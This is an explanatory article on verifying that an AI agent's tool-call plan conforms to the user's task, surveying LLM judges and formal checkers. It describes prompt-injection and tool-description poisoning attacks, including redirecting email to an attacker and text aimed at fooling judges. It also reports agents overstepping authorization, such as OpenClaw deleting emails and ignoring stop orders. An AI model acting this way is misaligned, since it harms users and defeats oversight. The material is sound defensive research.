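# Verifying that an AI agent's plan of tool calls is equivalent to its assigned task

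## What it means for a plan of tool calls to match a task

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) operates other software. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent turns it into calls to tools such as a calendar, mail server, database or payment service. Verifying the agent's plan means establishing that those calls do what the user asked and nothing the user would have refused. Programmers have long checked programs against requirements, but here the requirement is a sentence or two of English, and the agent writes the program as it goes, often one step at a time. No general solution exists yet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

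### Agents, tool calls and plans

Most agents run a simple loop, which *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes compactly. The model reads the conversation so far and outputs either an action or a final answer. If it outputs an action, the surrounding program executes it in the environment, which moves from state $e$ to state $e'$ and returns an observation $o$. The program appends the action and the observation to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn. Only write actions can change the state, so $e' = e$ after a read-only action.

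A *tool call* is a single invocation of an outside function. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) represents it as a pair consisting of the chosen tool and its input. A *plan* is the sequence, partial order or program of tool calls that the agent intends to execute. A partial order requires some calls to come before others and leaves the rest of the order open. A *trace* is the record of the calls the agent actually made, with their arguments and results. An agent that picks one call at a time may never write down a plan. A checker can then examine only the next call before it runs and the trace afterwards, when actions such as sending an email have already happened.

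A *side effect* is any change a call makes outside the agent, whether or not the task asked for it, so moving a meeting is a side effect even when the task is to move it. Reading a file has little or no side effect, but a read can still be unacceptable.

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common interface for discovering and calling tools that somebody else runs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the agent's side of the connection sends one kind of message to list a server's tools and another to call one of them, and the list may change over time. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each tool a unique name and a schema, which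 is a machine-readable description of the arguments it takes. The example call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on the current version names a tool, "search", and passes it a single argument, "otters". The tool then runs on someone else's machine, and the agent knows only what the tool's operator wrote about it, perhaps with a few optional hints about its effects.

### One request and four calls

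Take the request "Move Friday's planning meeting to 3 pm and tell Ana the new time." Four calls are enough:

- **F** finds the planning meeting in Friday's calendar and returns the event's identifier.
- **C** looks up Ana's email address.
- **U** updates the event to start at 3 pm, using the identifier from F.
- **S** sends an email with the new time, using the address from C.

U must run after F, and S must run after C. No data passes between U and S, so the four calls can run in several orders. A careful agent would still run U before S, because if S ran first and U then failed, Ana would have the wrong time.

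Here are three plans an agent might produce. D is an additional call that deletes a calendar event.

| Plan | Calls | Calendar afterwards | Email | Conforms to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As asked | F, C, U, S | Planning meeting at 3 pm | Ana gets the new time | Yes |
| Wrong recipient | F, C, U, S | Planning meeting at 3 pm | A different Ana gets the new time | No |
| Extra deletion | F, C, D, U, S | Planning meeting at 3 pm, dentist appointment gone | Ana gets the new time | No |

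The plan with the wrong recipient uses the same four tools in the same order as the good one. Perhaps C returned two people called Ana and the agent took the top entry. Anyone who checked only the tool names or only the calendar would pass it. In the plan with the extra deletion, the agent found a dentist appointment at 3 pm on Friday and removed it to clear the slot. Everything the user asked for has happened, so a checker that tests only for the requested results would pass this plan too.

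### Conformance and equivalence

The phrase "equivalent to the task" conflates two relations that need different checks. The first is *conformance*, which holds between a plan and a task. A request in English almost always permits more than one course of action. If $E(T)$ is the set of executions that a task $T$ permits, a plan $p$ conforms to $T$ when $p$ is in $E(T)$. The second is *plan equivalence*, which holds between two plans only relative to a stated measure $m$ of what matters. Plans $p$ and $q$ are equivalent under $m$ when $m(p) = m(q)$, where $m$ might return the final state of the calendar or the list of emails sent.

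Neither conformance to a task nor equivalence between plans implies the other. The task "Book a hotel near the station for under 100 euros" may permit five different hotels. A plan to book any of them conforms, but no sensible measure would treat two plans that book different hotels as equivalent. So when a checker finds that an agent's plan differs from a reference plan written in advance, the difference is weak evidence that the agent's plan is wrong, unless the task allowed only one outcome.

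The converse inference also fails, and this failure is more dangerous. A plan can be equivalent to a conforming plan and still not conform, if the measure ignores something the user cares about. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. One run uses only the contact record provided. Another searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Searching alters no record, so comparing the databases before and after would put the two runs in the same class. Conformance carries over from $p$ to any equivalent $q$ only if the permitted set $E(T)$ contains every plan that $m$ treats as equivalent to $p$. Anyone who proposes a measure of equivalence for a task is therefore also claiming that nothing outside the measure matters to the task.

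The checker is given the user's sentence, not $E(T)$, and the sentence leaves some things open. For example, it is unclear whether the agent may tell the other people invited to the planning meeting. Many calendars notify them automatically, and most users would be glad of it, but the user mentioned only Ana.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, approximate the permitted set with an "authorization contract", a triple $(I, C, O)$. $I$ is the instruction, $C$ a list of completion criteria and $O$ a list of actions outside the authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in $C$, and it is out of authorization if it contains at least one action in $O$. The two judgments are independent. In one of their cases, the user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum; the agent publishes some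 of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. Both that run and the plan that deletes the dentist appointment complete the task but are out of authorization. Because $O$ contains only the actions somebody thought to list, a run that oversteps in a way nobody foresaw is judged to be within authorization.

Dantas and colleagues define the verification problem more narrowly. They write $\pi \models \varphi$ when a plan $\pi$ satisfies a safety property $\varphi$, a formula about which events occur and in what order. For example, $\varphi$ might require authentication before any access to data. Safety properties can rule out bad plans, but an agent can satisfy many of these properties by doing nothing. This is presumably why their measure of success, the safe success rate, counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its plan satisfied $\varphi$.

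### Measures of sameness, from strict to loose

The strictest measure is *identical calls*, which requires the same tools with the same arguments in the same order. It is easy to compute but rejects many harmless variations. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a defence that compares an agent's calls with a reference set, and gives the example of a date argument written as "last_week" in one place and "lastweek" in another. In the meeting example, one run might write "3 pm" and another "15:00". The body of the email is harder to compare because a language model will rarely phrase a message the same way twice, so the measure needs a rule for which differences in wording count.

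A looser measure accepts *the same calls in another permitted order*. F and C only read, and neither uses the other's result, so their order cannot matter to the user, but it can still vary for reasons unrelated to the task. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied customer-service tasks in which an agent has two useful records to read and may read them in either order without changing any business data. They reversed the order in which the account listed its records. Without a plan to follow, the share of runs in which the agent chose the originally first record fell by between 63.3 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Two runs of the same model on the same request can therefore fail the test of identical calls because the account listed its records in a different order.

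A still looser measure is *the same final state*, which allows the calls themselves to differ. An agent could move the meeting with a single update, or delete the event and create a new one at 3 pm with the same title and guests. The plans are equivalent under this measure if the two calendars look alike at the end. The measure also ignores reads, so it misses the search through a manager's mailbox. Scoring for the benchmark tasks that Li and colleagues took from retail and airline customer service covers the final database, but also certain required actions and whether the agent communicated the required information to the customer.

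The loosest of the usual measures is *the same effects visible to anyone outside*. It covers only what Ana, the other guests and any connected service could notice, so it excludes the internal revision number of a calendar entry, which no person ever sees.

This ranking depends on what "final state" covers. If it covers everything, including every inbox and log, then plans that agree on it will mostly agree on what people can see as well. But real checkers compare a snapshot of only one or two databases. Suppose an agent moves the meeting to 2:30 by mistake and corrects it to 3 pm a second later. The calendar ends up right, but the guests receive two notices, one of them false. A checker that compares only the calendar would treat this plan as equal to the good one, even though the guests can see the difference. The last two measures therefore overlap, but neither contains the other, and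 any comparison of final states should specify which state it covers.

### What a checker can decide

A *straight-line* plan is a sequence of calls with no branches or loops. If a checker has a model of each tool that specifies a call's precondition and its effect on the state, it can simulate the plan without making the calls. It starts from the current calendar and address book, tests the precondition of F, computes what F returns, and moves on to C. After four steps it has the final calendar and the one email. To compare two straight-line plans from the same starting state, the checker simulates both and compares the results. Checking that they agree from every possible starting state takes more computation, but the process always finishes if there are finitely many records and possible values. Researchers already check plans in roughly this way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based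 Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes it as established practice to validate LLM-generated plans against PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is used to specify each action's preconditions and effects.

The verdict is only as reliable as the model of the tools. If the model of U omits the fact that the calendar notifies every guest, the paper run omits those notices too, and the checker will approve a plan without checking them.

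If agents can write their plans as programs with unrestricted loops and conditions, equivalence between plans is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every pair, even with a perfect model of the tools. Suppose plan A sends Ana one email and stops, while plan B first runs a program M, discards the result, and then sends the same email. M can be any program that only computes and affects nothing outside itself. The two plans have the same effects exactly when M halts. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any such M halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, so whether an arbitrary program conforms to a task is also undecidable.

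This rules out a method that always answers and is always right, but it leaves room for methods that settle the common cases and return "unknown" for the others. For example, a loop over ten guests unrolls into a straight-line plan of ten calls. A designer who needs a definite answer every time can restrict the language in which the agent writes its plans, and most office errands could probably still be written in it.

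### Where mismatches come from

Some mismatches are honest errors, in which the agent misreads the request, guesses an identifier, or calls a tool before its preconditions hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* reports 1,800 validated episodes with four models, six prompting methods and three agent designs. Violated preconditions ended most of the failed episodes, and the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Agents with a memory for reflecting on their failures, or a second component to criticise their work, did no better than agents that used a plain loop of reasoning and acting. Violated preconditions do show up when the plan runs. If U runs with a made-up identifier, for example, the calendar returns an error. But sending the email to the wrong Ana violates no precondition, so a checker has to catch it by comparing the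 address with what the user meant.

Attackers cause other mismatches. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in data that the agent will read, to redirect its actions. For example, the description field of Friday's meeting might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the guest list to an outside address. F returns that text with the event, and the model can't reliably distinguish it from the user's words. False tool descriptions can also redirect an agent. *Think Twice Before You Act* models an agent as choosing its next action based on its memory and the descriptions of all the tools it can see. A tool's operator, who with MCP may well be a stranger, can therefore steer a plan by describing the tool falsely, even before the agent has read any document or email.

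The remaining source is overreach without an attacker, where the model does more than its instructions allow because the extra step looks useful. In 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It trashed and archived hundreds of them and kept going when she ordered it to stop. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces, Yue blamed the size of the inbox, which had forced the agent to compress its record of the conversation. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* explains that this step, called context compaction, summarises a long session to make room for more. According to Yue, her original instruction was lost in the process.

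By that account, the overreach began as an unintentional memory error, so one source of mismatch can lead to another. A checker that kept its own copy of the instruction could have caught the mismatch without knowing its cause, because "suggest, and wait" does not permit deleting an email.

How often agents overreach is hard to say, because the available figures come from tests that encourage it. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and tested four models on them in 6,864 runs. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate. Ordinary pressures led to overreach more often than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a defence that stops only attackers would miss much of the problem. Agents overstepped in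 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, against 21.6% of the others, but this is a correlation and the more cautious runs may differ in other ways.

Cao and colleagues got higher figures from a harsher test. Each of their 648 tasks can be finished by a permitted but laborious route, and each also offers a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of its runs and overstepped in 57.1%. It completed the task without overstepping in only 39.9%. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. A human audit of 20 tasks also found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them, so some of the overreach may have been hard to avoid. But in 86.18% of the tasks they analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping in at least one run. Even after a generous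 allowance for flawed tasks, scoring task completion alone would have counted many non-conforming runs as successes.

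## Asking a language model whether the plan fits the request

One way to check a plan is to give it and the original request to a second language model, the *judge*, and ask whether they match. If the request is to move a meeting and the plan also deletes a dentist appointment, most people can tell at a glance, without a formula, that the deletion isn't part of the task. A language model usually can too.

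A language model that judges a finished plan has a narrower task than the agent that wrote it. The agent has to choose from dozens of tools and fill in their arguments while its context fills up with other people's text. The judge only answers yes or no, which *IntentGuard* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a constrained judgment, in contrast to open-ended planning. Nobody has to write a formal specification first, so the judge can handle new tools and requests that no developer foresaw. Because the judge doesn't carry out the task, it also doesn't have to read everything the agent read. If an instruction hidden in a calendar entry misled the agent, that entry can't mislead a judge that never receives it.

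### Does this call serve the task?

Before the current generation of agents, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Task Shield* that a defence against prompt injection should check whether an action serves the user's task, rather than whether it is harmful. If a user wants to move a meeting, for example, forwarding the guest list does nothing to help. A filter for harmful actions may still let it through, because forwarding a guest list isn't harmful in itself.

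In Task Shield, a language model extracts every instruction from each new message. The user's instructions become the list of goals. The model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction from the agent or a tool contributes to each goal. Intermediate steps count, so an instruction to check which rooms are free scores high when the user wants to book one. If the scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

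Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. With GPT-4o as both agent and shield, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. The test covered only one benchmark and one family of models, both now old.

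A contribution score measures whether an action helps with the task, though, and actions that go beyond the user's request often do help. Deleting the dentist appointment frees the 3 pm slot, so it plausibly contributes to moving the meeting and gets a score above zero. Task Shield's rule is therefore much better suited to catching instructions from third parties than to catching an agent that does too much for its own user.

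In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) give the judge more context. Their AlignmentCheck, which they call experimental, is part of a set of guardrails from Meta. It compares the agent's whole trace and written reasoning with the user's goal, because an injected instruction can look harmless until the agent's behaviour starts to drift. On Meta's own test, it caught over 80% of hijacked runs and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of the others. On recorded AgentDojo traces from ten models, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, but task completion fell from 47.7% to 43.1% and the check added considerable delay. An attack counted as stopped if the judge raised a flag at any point in the recorded trace. A live system needs the flag before the harmful action happens, so its attack success rate could be higher.

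Microsoft announced a commercial check of this kind at its Build conference in 2025, according to ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft's *Task Adherence* describes the service. A developer sends it the list of tools and the messages between user, agent and tools, and it returns a true-or-false flag and, when it detects a problem, a reason. In one example, the user asks the agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent prepares to send it. The service flags the call as premature because the user never asked for the email to be sent. Detecting overreach depends on this finer distinction between actions the user requested and actions that only contribute to the goal.

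Microsoft also recommends using the service to defend against prompt injection, and suggests that developers block flagged calls, log them or require approval. The documentation gives no error rates. According to the documentation, the service was tested only in English and has a limit of 100,000 characters, which a long agent session could exceed. More importantly, the messages include whatever the tools returned, so the judge's input includes the same text that may have misled the agent.

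### VISTA and the isolated judge

Cheng and colleagues built the VISTA system to keep such text away from the judge. They were concerned with *tool metadata poisoning*, an attack through tool descriptions. An agent that connects to several MCP servers loads all their tool descriptions into its context, including those of tools it will never use. One poisoned description in *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains an instruction to change the recipient of any email to the attacker's address for "secure routing". The agent then sends the message to the attacker through the legitimate mail tool, without ever running the poisoned one.

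Wang and colleagues tried three forms of the attack on 20 model configurations from 2025 and earlier, with tools from 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and every model refused in under 3% of cases. The most successful form, at 46.7%, changed an argument of a call that the user wanted anyway. In the meeting example, this form changes only the address in S.

VISTA intercepts a finished plan before any of it runs. It treats the plan as a sequence of calls $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$. For each call it builds an *isolated verification context* containing

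- the user's request,
- the name of the server,
- the chosen tool and its description,
- the arguments.

VISTA discards the description of every tool except the one called, so the judge never receives the rule about secure routing if that rule is in another tool's description.

The judge makes two checks on each call. For the choice of tool, it extracts the core intent of the request, summarises what the tool would do with these arguments, and compares the two. For the arguments, it labels where each value came from, its *provenance*. The label is "User_Query" if the user stated the value, "Tool_Default" if the tool's schema specifies it as a default, and "Illegitimate" if it came from anywhere else. When a value comes from the user, the judge also checks that the agent has preserved its meaning. The call passes only if both checks succeed, and the plan passes only if every call does:

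$$V(q, \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle) = 1 \iff V_{\text{step}}(q, a_i) = 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $q$ is the user's request. The redirected email fails on provenance, since the user never mentioned the attacker's address and no schema contains it. One such argument sinks the whole plan.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark, MCPIntentEval, from the MCPTox data. It has 7,967 responses from seven agent models, covering 45 servers and 353 tools, and they relabelled each response as matching the user's intent or not. The mismatches include ordinary mistakes as well as successful attacks. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives each method's range over the seven datasets and its time and token use.

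| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Time (s) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard | 39.86–76.28 | 39.17–72.21 | 10.53 | 2,307 |
| MCIP | 65.94–79.46 | 66.18–78.81 | 9.57 | 3,031 |
| LLM-D | 71.96–90.59 | 75.51–93.99 | 6.28 | 4,838 |
| LLM-D+ | 79.45–86.59 | 81.48–91.24 | 6.66 | 5,162 |
| VISTA | 95.95–99.53 | 94.95–97.93 | 7.29 | 3,956 |

In Cheng and colleagues' table, VISTA beats the best baseline on every dataset, by between 8.51 and 20.05 points of accuracy, but their text gives the largest gain as 13.13%. They also report up to 90% fewer false positives (good plans that the checker flags), but they plot those rates for only two of the datasets. A seven-second delay is tolerable before a bank transfer but irritating before a calendar lookup, and they don't specify whether that time covers one call or a whole plan.

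The accuracies are a safer comparison than the F1 scores, which are inconsistent on one of the seven datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for whichever class counts as positive. Together with the accuracy $A$, it determines the share of a dataset that a method correctly labelled positive, which is $F_1(1-A)/(2(1-F_1))$. On that dataset, this share is about 17% for VISTA and 74% for LLM-D. But VISTA got less than 1% of the dataset wrong, so only about 17% of it can be positive, and LLM-D can't have correctly labelled 74% of it positive. The two rows may count different classes as positive.

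### Where an argument may come from

Taken literally, VISTA's rule rejects the plan that does what the user asked. F searches for Friday's planning meeting and C looks up "Ana", both in the user's own words. But the identifier in U comes from F, and the address in S comes from C. The user stated neither value and neither is a default, so the rule makes both "Illegitimate". Almost any plan in which one call uses the result of another would fail for the same reason.

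In practice, the judge may be more lenient and accept an address beginning with "ana" as a match for "Ana". It will then probably accept the other Ana's address too, because isolation removed the evidence that would distinguish them along with the attacker's text.

Timing is also a problem. A plan completed before F runs can contain only a placeholder such as "the result of F", because the identifier doesn't exist yet. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how the judge should label a placeholder. An agent that picks its calls one at a time would have the real identifier once F had run, but there would be no complete plan for VISTA to check.

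The benchmark can't settle any of this, because it covers the attack well but ordinary office tasks rather poorly. In the MCPTox procedure, the agent receives one query, and Wang and colleagues record the calls it chooses without feeding any tool results back to it. The agent therefore has no genuine identifier to pass along, only values from the request or values it made up. VISTA could have reached its accuracy of 96% or more even if it rejects every plan that depends on an earlier result.

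A natural fix is to add a fourth label for values that an approved earlier call returned. Ordinary code could assign it by comparing each argument with a log of results, so no model would have to read the results. The good plan would then pass. But F also returns the meeting's description field, and if an attacker has written an address there, that address would get the same label. The designer still has to decide which parts of which results the user's request authorises.

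In Task Shield, Jia and colleagues accept a tool's output as supporting information, as when an agent looks up a dentist's contact details to book an appointment. They also let a to-do list create new tasks if the user has asked the agent to complete it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter system, which checks whether the user's intent authorises the source of an argument. It relies on a hand-curated registry and directory of aliases, the kind of records that could settle which address belongs to Ana. Mismatches in these records led to false blocks in 5 of 20 replayed cases. When the system had to infer which arguments carry authority, it missed 25.9% of them. The evaluation left out chained calls, so it also doesn't test the step from C to S.

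### Faults that lie between calls

VISTA's rule has a gap in the other direction too. Suppose the agent runs F, C and S but forgets U. Ana hears about a new time and the meeting stays where it was. Each of the three calls suits the request, so the check on tool choice has no reason to reject any of them. Taken literally, an empty plan passes as well, since it contains no call that fails. (Small error rates on single calls also add up over a long plan, a separate difficulty.)

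Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that language models miss faults of this kind because fluent descriptions of the steps distract them from how the steps connect. Their verifier represents the plan as a graph. Each node is a tool with a description of the step, and each edge is a dependency or an ordering. A graph neural network, which updates its representation of each node using the node's neighbours, then scores the plausibility of the whole plan and the risk of each node and edge.

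To train the network, Hao and colleagues damaged correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting intermediate steps, or merging several steps into one. They kept only damaged plans whose tools still had compatible input and output types, so the network couldn't rely on spotting type errors. When a new plan scores too low, a language model may replace or insert tools at the risky places, and the system keeps the edit only if the score goes up.

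When GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go, the graph-network verifier raised the share of plans that exactly matched the reference from 34.2% to 43.8% on machine-learning tasks and from 72.8% to 78.76% on everyday services. On everyday services, asking the model to revise its own plan without any diagnosis lowered the share to 48.2%, and a language-model verifier with suggestions lowered it to 46.8%. Connections between steps seem to matter a great deal. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with a network that scores the parts largely independently, the result was sometimes worse than using no verifier.

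These figures measure agreement with one reference plan, so an equally good alternative lowers them. The method also needs thousands of correct plans to learn from. It would have a fair chance of detecting the missing U but no chance of detecting the wrong Ana, because the graph contains no argument values and the two plans therefore produce the same graph. Its training also did not include superfluous calls such as D. VISTA and GNNVerifier fail on largely different plans, which is a reason to combine them.

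A language model can also review the whole plan at once. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a critic between the model that plans and the model that executes. The critic checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out, and whether the dependencies between steps hold. It approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, and it can send the plan back at most twice. Jiang and colleagues chose this default because language models asked to correct themselves tend to report problems that aren't there, which fits the drop that Hao and colleagues saw.

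On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool use, GLM-5.1 wrote the plans, GPT-5.4 criticised them and MiniMax-M2.7 executed them. This team solved 83.8% of the tasks, while the best team without a critic, in which GPT-5.4 planned, solved 80.4%. The team with the critic cost 3.9 cents a task rather than 7.0, because auditing a short plan takes less work than writing one. But when GLM-5.1 criticised GPT-5.4's plans, the score fell to 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth its cost only if it could have planned better than the planner.

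The two results probably concern different faults, which would explain why VISTA does so well with a small judge even though the other result seems to count against the claim that checking is the easier job. A model can notice that the user never mentioned an address by reading one sentence carefully, but it has to know how to do the task to notice that a step is missing. If so, a small judge can guard against tampered arguments, but only a strong one can confirm that a plan is complete.

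The right default also depends on the kind of fault. Approving by default suits a planner that makes honest mistakes, because reporting a defect that doesn't exist leads to a needless revision. It is a poor choice against an attacker, who only has to avoid an obvious defect to get a plan approved. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite default and has the system refuse a call or ask the user when it can't put a bound on what the call would do.

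### Attacking the judge

The judge is also a language model, so it makes its own mistakes, and anyone who can get text into its context can try to steer it. Using the same model as agent and judge, as Jia and colleagues did, makes it more likely that the same text will mislead both.

Isolation is the best available defense, and it is a good one against the attacks in MCPTox, which work through the description of a tool that the agent doesn't call. VISTA discards that description. The judges in AlignmentCheck and Microsoft's service receive much more of the agent's history, which helps them detect drift but also exposes them to more of what an attacker wrote.

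Some of the attacker's text can still reach an isolated judge, because the judge needs the description of the *chosen* tool to know what it does. Wang and colleagues found that in 18.9% of the failed attacks the agent had called the poisoned tool. They scored those as failures because the attack was no longer stealthy, but in those cases VISTA would show its judge the poisoned description. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* acknowledges a similar limit, that a check on intent may not detect the deception if the user's request would allow the poisoned tool anyway. A false description of the mail tool could therefore mislead both the agent and the judge.

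Injected text can also reach the judge through the arguments of the tool calls. The agent writes these arguments after reading content that may be untrusted, and an email body has room for a paragraph addressed to the judge. Long text fields are also hard to check for provenance, because most of their wording comes from the agent and no single source accounts for it. The system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* doesn't inspect such fields, and attacks that hid data in them succeeded in 4 of 8 cases. Attackers who know the defence can also tune their text to it, so attack success rates measured with attacks written in advance are probably too low for all of these judges.

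One response is to rely on the model less. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that derives a structured plan once, from the user's objective and a fixed catalogue of tools, before it audits any call. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. The routine check therefore takes little compute and is repeatable, and text in a tool's result can't change the plan. But the model never examines a wrong call that happens to match the plan.

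## Turning the task into a formal specification and checking the plan

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same plan, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through the text it reads. The alternative is to translate the request into a formula or a set of goal conditions and use ordinary code to check whether the plan satisfies them. The code returns the same verdict every time, and the text of an email can't manipulate it because it compares values and doesn't interpret prose. When a plan fails, the code can identify the failing step and the missing condition so that the agent can repair the plan. It can also check every branch of a plan before the agent makes any calls.

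He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, show how far this can go. Their agent writes its plan in a small programming language with tool calls and if/else branches. Each tool has a contract, which states the tool's precondition and what it guarantees afterwards. An automated prover then works through the plan. For each point $s$ it keeps a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that covers every situation the plan could have reached by then. If the plan calls tool $a$ with arguments $v$ after testing a condition $g$, the prover has to show that

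$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v),$$

where $P_a$ is the tool's precondition. It also has to show that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policies of the domain. One airline policy requires the agent to confirm that no flight has already taken place before it cancels a reservation. An example plan looks up the reservation, tests whether the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels. The prover rejects it, because one path leads to a cancellation without the check on past flights.

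On 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling, with four different models, no run violated a specification. No competing method kept more than 93% of the tasks free of violations with any model in any domain. The agent also completed more tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. Checking the plan in advance raised the share of airline tasks without violations only from 74% to 80% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% with Gemini 3 Flash, partly because an agent can depart from its plan. Reaching 100% required a monitor that blocks violating calls at run time.

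### Validating the plan for the meeting

A classical plan validator is simpler than this prover and much older. It represents a state as the set of facts that are true. An action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, facts it adds and facts it deletes, so running it in state $s$ gives

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Under the standard definition, a plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it, $\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}$, and the goal holds at the end, $G \subseteq s_n$. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) also uses this definition.

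Suppose the planning meeting is at 11 am on Friday and the dentist appointment is at 3 pm. The goal consists of two facts, "planning meeting at 3 pm" and "Ana informed". Someone has described the four tools as follows.

| Call | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (find event) | none | event identifier known | nothing |
| C (look up contact) | none | Ana's address known | nothing |
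| U (update event) | event identifier known | planning meeting at 3 pm | planning meeting at 11 am |
| S (send email) | Ana's address known | Ana informed | nothing |

The validator starts with the two calendar facts. F and C require nothing, so after these two steps the state also contains the identifier and the address. U requires the identifier, which is in the state, and replaces 11 am with 3 pm. S requires the address, which is also there, and adds "Ana informed". Both goal facts are now in the state, so the plan is valid. If the agent had left out C, the validator would have stopped at S and reported that Ana's address was missing. The amount of work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

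The same validator also accepts the plans with the extra deletion and the wrong recipient. To exclude the deletion, whoever writes the goal has to add that every other event stays unchanged. The plan with the wrong recipient passes because the model records only that an address is known, not whose it is. The validator also accepts a plan that sends the email before updating the calendar, because S requires only an address.

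The restriction that would prevent the last fault, calling S only when the planning meeting is at 3 pm, belongs to the task. It should not be a precondition of S, because S is a general mail tool and most emails have nothing to do with this meeting. Stating it requires a language for rules about a whole sequence of calls.

### A rule about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual choice. It takes ordinary statements that are true or false at each step and adds operators such as *always*, *eventually* and *until*. Let $u$ be true at a step where the calendar update succeeds, and $s$ at a step where an email announcing the new time goes out. The rule "no email announcing the new time before the update has succeeded" becomes

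$$(\neg s\ \text{ until }\ u)\ \lor\ \text{always}\ \neg s.$$

The first half requires $s$ to stay false up to a step where $u$ is true. The second half covers runs in which the agent never announces anything.

In the order F, C, U, S, no email goes out in the first two steps, and the update succeeds in the third. The first half holds, so the email in the fourth step is allowed. In the order F, C, S, U, the email goes out in the third step, before any update, so both halves fail at that step. No later call can undo the violation, so a checker that examines each call before it runs can refuse S.

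The symbol $u$ stands for a successful update, not just a call to U. If U returns an error and the agent sends the email anyway, the calls are in the right order but the run breaks the rule. Because nobody knows before execution whether U will succeed, the checker has to either assume that it will or require a plan with a branch that sends the email only after a success.

To rule out an idle agent, the specification also needs something like "eventually $s$". No checker can refute that part halfway through, because the agent might still send the email. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) separates such rules from those that a partial trace can already break. It records each step of a trace as a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. Rules over these records can cover every value of some kind, such as "every opened file must eventually be closed". Before each call, the software appends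 the call to the trace so far and tests the rules that a partial trace can break. It tests the other rules when the run ends, then computes a compliance score, which is the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfied.

To test models on this, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 workflow templates for arithmetic tools with meaningless names, in which a correct run takes 2 to 50 calls. Seven models each made 360 runs without enforcement, and their average scores ranged from 0.596 to 0.909. Every model did worst on the overall order of its calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, so checking only its answers would have missed nearly all of these ordering failures. Blocking violating calls with a warning, but allowing them if the agent insisted, improved the scores of five of the seven models.

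Some of these violations may be harmless. A program generated the rules from one correct trace per task, so a rule can forbid a different order of steps that would have worked just as well. The figures therefore measure how closely agents follow a given procedure. Following it may well be part of the task in a hospital or a bank, but not when someone moves a meeting.

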